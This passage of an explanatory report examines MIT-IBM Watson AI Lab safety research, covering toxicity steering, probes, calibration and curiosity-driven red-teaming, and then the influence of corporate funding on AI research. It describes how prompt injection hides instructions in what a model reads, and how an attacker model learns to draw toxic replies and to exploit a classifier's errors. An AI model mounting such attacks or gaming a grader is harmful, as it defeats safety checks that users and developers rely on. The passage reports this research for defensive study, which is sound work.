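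Ko and colleagues proved that this rule best balances a high expected margin against closeness to the model's original probabilities. The proof covers one token at a time and takes the boundary as given, so it does not guarantee that the finished text will be harmless.

For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and an automatic service called Perspective API scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5. The SASA figures are for the strongest setting tested, β = 500.

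| Model | Prompts | Worst score, before → after | Prompts with a toxic continuation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic | 0.327 → 0.083 | 19.1% → 0.8% |
| Llama-2-7b | RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic | 0.323 → 0.101 | 19.0% → 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7b | RealToxicityPrompts, challenging | 0.870 → 0.426 | 97.4% → 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7b | AttaQ | 0.468 → 0.142 | 37.9% → 1.8% |
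| Llama-2-7b | BOLD | 0.214 → 0.023 | 3.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct | RealToxicityPrompts, challenging | 0.727 → 0.234 | 89.2% → 17.1% |

The text also became less fluent. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more natural writing. With Llama-2, perplexity rose from 5.14 to 7.59 on non-toxic prompts and from 5.28 to 7.20 on challenging ones. With GPT2-Large, it nearly doubled, from 6.62 to 12.12. The *MIT IBM Watson AI Lab Newsletter April 2025* (2025) was therefore wrong to say the improvement came "without sacrificing fluency". MIT's *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025) opens with the same claim but later acknowledges that stronger detoxification made the text less fluent.

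The main rival method, RAD, uses a separate model to score candidate tokens. On challenging prompts, SASA's output was less toxic and slightly more fluent than RAD's at the strongest setting. On non-toxic prompts RAD did better, with a toxicity of 0.143 at a perplexity of 6.41, compared with 0.146 at 7.34 for SASA. SASA was much faster than RAD, taking 3.1 hours on a Llama-2 test compared with RAD's 5.6. The unmodified model took 2.9 hours.

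The comments used to train SASA and the Perspective API used to grade it both came from Jigsaw, a Google unit, so SASA and its grader may miss the same kinds of harmful language. Results on short continuations are also weak evidence of how SASA would perform in longer conversations.

SASA reads the model's internal state but does not alter it. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), an IBM Research toolkit that Ko helped to develop, distinguishes methods that modify a model's activations, the numbers its units produce, from methods that modify how it chooses words. SASA modifies how the model chooses words, whereas GAN Dissection changed activations.

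### Probes and vLLM Hook: monitoring models in use

SASA's boundary is a simple probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. Developers use probes to flag answers that may be unsafe or wrong. Like the first step of GAN Dissection, a probe can show that the state contains certain information, such as whether text is toxic, but not that the model uses it.

A probe can also miss bad answers, and it usually gives a single score without indicating how reliable that score is. MIT student Andrey Bryutkin worked on this problem in the lab's 2025 summer program with Veronika Thost of IBM and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT. Hinkel (2025) reports in *Charting the future of AI, from safer answers to faster thinking* that they examined how a probe responded to changes in the prompt and to data unlike its training examples. This helped them find kinds of input on which the probe was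 unreliable and training examples that might be mislabeled. Hinkel gives no figures for how many errors the method catches.

A probe is useful in a working product only if it can read the model's internal state. Many companies run language models on vLLM, open-source software designed for speed, which does not normally let developers read or change that state. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that lets them do both. Its passive mode copies selected parts of the state for analysis without changing the output, and its active mode alters the state while the model generates text.

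In passive mode, the software can detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. The developer selects attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on at each step; the example settings for one Granite model list 41. The software then measures how much of these heads' attention goes to the developer's instructions, and a low share suggests an attack. A probe can also estimate, before an AI agent acts, whether its next action would follow instructions hidden in a tool's output. In active mode, developers can compare a model's activations with and without an instruction, then add the difference to make the model follow that instruction more closely.

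Ko and colleagues present these uses as demonstrations and do not measure how well the add-on catches attacks or errors. They report that the November 2026 version slows text generation only slightly by default, but warn that reading too many internal states can make a model much slower.

vLLM Hook is best counted as an IBM project with close ties to the lab. Its maintainers give IBM addresses and do not list the lab as a funder, but they say the project began when David Cox, the lab's IBM director, asked whether their techniques worked on vLLM. Kenney Ng, who co-leads AI research at the successor lab, was also one of the presenters of Ko, Chen and Ng, in *vLLM-Hook*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July 2026.

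IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose model recommends a rival's product 1 percent of the time. In the example, vLLM Hook identifies "exactly which connections" seem responsible and applies a fix. But according to Ko and colleagues, developers must work out which internal states matter before they use the add-on, and that step is outside the project's scope.

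The add-on works only on open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. IBM reports that 84 of the 150 highest-performing language models are open-weight, but only one of them, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is in the top ten. Outside researchers can therefore use these methods on many capable models, but for the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic they depend on the access those companies allow.

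## What company funding does to safety research

IBM sells AI to businesses, and much of the lab's work on trustworthy AI is useful to those customers. For example, a company that uses a language model needs to know which answers to check. The model's confidence helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. Training a model to follow instructions often makes its calibration worse.

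### Thermometer: correcting a model's confidence

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, built on a standard correction called temperature scaling. Before softmax turns a language model's score s for each possible answer into a probability, temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, the temperature τ:

confidence in answer i = e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ)

Suppose a model assigns scores of 2 and 0 to two possible answers. At a temperature of 1, its confidence in the first answer is 88 percent. A temperature of 2 halves the scores to 1 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 73 percent. If the model is right on about 73 percent of such questions, 2 is the better temperature. The first answer still has the higher score, so the model's answer doesn't change.

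Developers usually find the temperature by testing the model on questions with known answers, but they often have none for a new task. Thermometer is a small neural network that predicts the temperature from the questions alone. It takes the language model's internal representation of each question and outputs a number, and the average of these numbers is the temperature for the task. Shen and colleagues trained it on many tasks with known answers, adjusting it so that its temperatures made the correct answers as probable as possible.

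To measure calibration, they sorted a model's answers into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose 60 answers have an average confidence of 90 percent and an accuracy of 70 percent, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 60 percent and an accuracy of 55 percent. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

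Shen and colleagues tested Llama-2-Chat 7B, a Meta model from 2023, on exam questions in 57 subjects. They trained Thermometer on 56 subjects, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for every subject. The average error fell from 0.260 to 0.078, and error fell in every subject. Fitting the temperature on the test subject's own answers, which Thermometer does not use, gave a slightly lower error of 0.062. A single temperature fitted on the other subjects gave 0.119. Asking the model to state its confidence in words gave 0.315, which is worse than no correction.

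Thermometer had less of an advantage in other tests. On 23 more varied tasks with Llama, it did about as well as a single shared temperature. On questions with free-form answers, it cut the error from 0.127 to 0.065, while the shared temperature cut it to 0.071. A developer who has about 30 labeled questions for a new task can do roughly as well with ordinary temperature scaling. But Thermometer slows the model by only about 0.5 percent, and a version trained on a small Llama model also improved the calibration of one ten times larger.

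The method corrects a model's overall confidence but is much less useful for picking out individual mistakes. When questions have two possible answers, using one temperature for the whole task doesn't change how the questions rank by the model's confidence, so a confident mistake stays near the top.

Four of the six researchers gave the lab as their affiliation, and the other two, including Maohao Shen, were at MIT. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Annual Report* (2024), IBM has used Shen's calibration method in developing its foundation models, the large general-purpose models it builds products on. The lab did not say which models, or how much their calibration improved.

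### Red-teaming with a reward for novelty

A well-calibrated model can still produce harmful text. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke such failures. Because human testers are slow and expensive, researchers have trained language models to do this. The attacking model writes a prompt, a classifier rates the toxicity of the target model's response, and training rewards the attacker for high ratings. But an attacker that finds a few successful prompts tends to repeat them, so developers learn little about the target's other weaknesses.

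Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for novelty. They compared each new prompt with the attacker's earlier ones, in both wording and meaning, and reduced the reward for close matches. In simplified form, the attacker learned to maximize

toxicity of the response + novelty of the prompt + randomness − distance from ordinary language

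with a weight on each term. Suppose an old prompt draws a response rated 0.9 for toxicity but loses 0.8 for repetition, while a new one gets 0.7 and loses only 0.1. Ignoring the other terms, the new prompt earns 0.6 and the old one 0.1, so the attacker keeps exploring.

The attacker found more prompts that worked against two models trained to follow instructions than earlier methods did, and the prompts were more varied. Hong and colleagues then tested the attacker on Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback to avoid toxic answers. Llama-2-7b-chat had given no toxic responses to a standard set of prompts, but the attacker found 196 prompts that drew responses the classifier rated as toxic. The attacker had 137 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as its target.

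Some of the 196 are probably the classifier's mistakes. The responses Hong and colleagues print in the main text read more like confused refusals than abuse, although the classifier gave most of them high toxicity ratings. An attacker trained on a classifier's ratings also learns to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The search method works with any automatic measure of harm, so a better classifier would make it more useful.

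The lab funded the project along with Hyundai, Quanta Computer, Amazon and US military research agencies. Two of the eight researchers, Aldo Pareja and Akash Srivastava, worked at the lab. Pareja set up the infrastructure for the Llama 2 tests, and Srivastava managed the project's computing. The researchers thank MIT's own supercomputing centers for the machines.

### Which projects the lab featured

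The lab featured 11 of its projects in its 2023–24 report. Judging by their descriptions, two had reliability or trust as their main aim. Luca Daniel's team tried to make neural networks respect physical laws, such as conservation of energy, when predicting how a system will change. Navid Azizan's team studied when to trust a foundation model's output. A looser count would add a project that taught people when to rely on an AI assistant and another on agents that ask a human when in serious doubt.

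The other seven covered wildlife monitoring, drug molecules, auction pricing, image recognition, training data selection and two kinds of model that combine language with other types of data. The lab chose these projects to show its range, so two in 11 is a poor estimate of the share of its money that went to trustworthy AI.

None of the 11 was mainly about AI systems escaping human control or harm from IBM's own products. The lab did support some work on social harm. Elsewhere in the report, the lab describes PhD student Jessy Han's study of racial disparities in reoffending and the effect of COMPAS, a widely used non-IBM risk score that critics consider biased.

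According to its directors, the lab's contributions to Granite included better tuning and alignment, lower computing costs and ways of "quantifying reliability for safety and fairness". Their longer account of work on language models covers cost in much more detail. One team cut a model's memory use to a quarter and tripled its speed, and another doubled the amount of text a model could handle at once. None of the account's detailed examples come from robustness, fairness or calibration, so the clearest case of reliability research reaching IBM's models is Shen's method, which appears in a student profile.

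### The case for the partnership

Universities cannot match the computing power of large companies. Neil Thompson, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed warned in *Science* in 2023 that this was pricing academics out of AI research, as MIT Sloan reported. They found that in 2021 companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. A partnership with IBM gives professors and students access to engineers, computing power and problems from working products.

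Such close collaboration is unusual. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, a 2026 study of AI preprints, reports that academics and company researchers write papers together much less often than they would if authors mixed at random. This is true in every subfield examined, even though teams have grown. The lab, by contrast, paired researchers from MIT and IBM on its projects.

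Supporters also point to careers. Irene Ko, who developed SASA, and Zhang-Wei Hong, who led the red-teaming project, both joined IBM after their PhDs at MIT. Ko had interned once at the lab and twice at IBM. *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment* (Hinkel, 2026) quotes Hong as saying the lab has a "way better academic collaboration policy" than other industrial labs, and reports Ko's view that working with IBM balanced pure research with practical value. Their praise is weak evidence because both now work for IBM and Hinkel writes for the lab. Seungwook Han, who left an engineering job at IBM to do research at MIT, said the lab felt academic because it was small and "organic".

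Hong's current work shows how a move to industry can change what a method is for. He still studies curiosity-driven exploration, but he also builds infrastructure for IBM's business agents, which read charts and query databases. He hopes to let models update their own weights, the numerical settings they learn in training, while they are being used. That could make agents more capable, but also make safety tests done before release out of date.

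The lab's researchers published widely, and both the Thermometer and red-teaming teams released their code. Company involvement does not always reduce openness much. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of AI in science, found that funding source explains only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of the variation in the outcomes it measured, less than the year or the field. Industry involvement was associated with 2.0 percentage points less openness among the 61,689 papers with complete data on authors' countries, but not in the full sample.

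Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) favored integrated partnerships between universities and companies over separate efforts. The paper also recommends that nonprofits act as intermediaries to protect research choices from commercial pressure and give academics access to company data. The lab had no such intermediary, and IBM helped choose its projects.

### The case against it

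A company can change what a field learns without asking anyone to alter a result. If five researchers study whether chatbots answer accurately, five equally honest researchers study whether chatbots manipulate customers, and a company funds only the first group, that group can hire more students, publish more papers and win more of the field's future jobs. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes this feedback between funding, publication and promotion, and stresses that it does not require dishonest researchers.

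In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology companies with the tobacco industry. By 1986 the industry's Council for Tobacco Research had boasted of giving more than $130 million to independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that the analogy is imperfect and that they chose it partly for the gut reaction it provokes. Court cases revealed the tobacco companies' motives, but no similar evidence exists for technology companies, so they do not claim that technology companies intend to distort research.

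The worry about the lab is that IBM's interests favor reliability for business customers. Those customers have reason to pay for calibrated answers and less biased hiring tools, but less reason to pay for research on whether advanced AI could escape human control. IBM also has little reason to fund research that might embarrass it. The term "trustworthy AI" could then come to cover only what makes a product easier to sell.

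Thompson's career is slight evidence against the strongest version of this worry. He is on the successor lab's staff list, which gives him a stake in the subject, but his membership evidently did not stop him from co-writing one of the best-known warnings about industry's power over AI research.

### How much research companies fund

Thompson, Ahmed and Wahed found that the share of leading AI conference papers with at least one company author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites figures from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, showing that industry produced 90 percent of notable models by 2024.

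Direct funding is less common than company authorship. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10 percent acknowledged company funding, while 51 percent had public or nonprofit funding. The company share peaked at 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors do not always name their funders.

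About 12 percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding. The money may have improved the papers or made them better known, but companies may also have picked researchers who were already successful.

Company funding appears more common when researchers count it over whole careers. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the funding history of 149, and 77 of these, or 52 percent, had received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies, including IBM. At MIT the figure was 22 of 36.

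The funding of 118 professors is unknown, so the overall share with company money could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of them had it, to 73 percent, if all of them did. Abdalla and Abdalla also report that, where funding was known, 58 percent of professors who had written about AI ethics had received company money, the same share they found for AI professors in general. They treat this as a sign of influence over ethics research, but companies may simply fund AI researchers, whether or not they study ethics.

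### Whether the topics differ

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, come closer to testing whether companies neglect certain risks. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at six universities, including MIT, and five companies, not including IBM. They used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from titles and abstracts, and searched the full collection for words linked to particular risks. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

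Companies devoted 16 percent of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent for universities, but the topics differed. The percentages in this table are shares of each group's papers on generative AI, calculated from Strauss and colleagues' counts.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
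| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their research as universities did to false statements and coding errors, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. This fits the worry that companies prefer to study failures their customers notice. The numbers are small, though, and a keyword search misses papers that use other terms. Relative to their output, universities did not study persuasion more than companies did, so commercial incentives cannot explain every gap.

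The study gives less support to the worry that company money crowds out research on loss of control. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies pay too much attention to the risk of autonomous AI and too little to harms from products already in use. The five companies they studied include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop some of the most advanced models and have their own reasons to study that risk. IBM is in a different business, and the lab's work on fairness and calibration is closer to the research Strauss and colleagues want. The effect of company money on loss-of-control research probably depends a great deal on the company.

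*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study of topic choice. It examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and found that 49 percent had ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through recent funding, collaboration or employment. Readers could identify a tie from the paper itself for only 20 percent of the papers.

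Papers about why people share misinformation had more company ties than expected, and papers about how platforms work had fewer. This would fit a company preference for research that blames users rather than products, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot show that funding caused the pattern. Researchers who study sharing may, for instance, need company data more often and so seek partnerships. The lab's funding is at least easier to see, since the red-teaming team named its funders and the Thermometer team listed the lab as an affiliation.

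### What MIT's researchers would have studied without IBM

All of these studies compare people who had company ties to people who didn't, or companies to universities, and none follows the same researchers with and without the money. A professor who already cared about calibration might have applied to the lab because IBM cared about it too, in which case IBM's money enabled the work without changing its direction. Hong's project had so many other funders that it might well have gone ahead without the lab.

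Ko's account is the closest to direct evidence. She told Hinkel that she worked on trustworthy AI with IBM researchers from the first day of her PhD because the lab funded it. The money seems to have drawn her toward safety research, but she did not say what she would have chosen without it, and another funder might have paid for work on a different safety problem.

A better test would use the lab's rankings of proposals to identify applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant, then compare what the two groups published over the next five years. The groups should be similar in ability and interests, so a lasting difference in topics would suggest that the funding caused it. This comparison would still miss any effect on professors who never applied, or who changed their ideas before applying to suit what they guessed IBM wanted.
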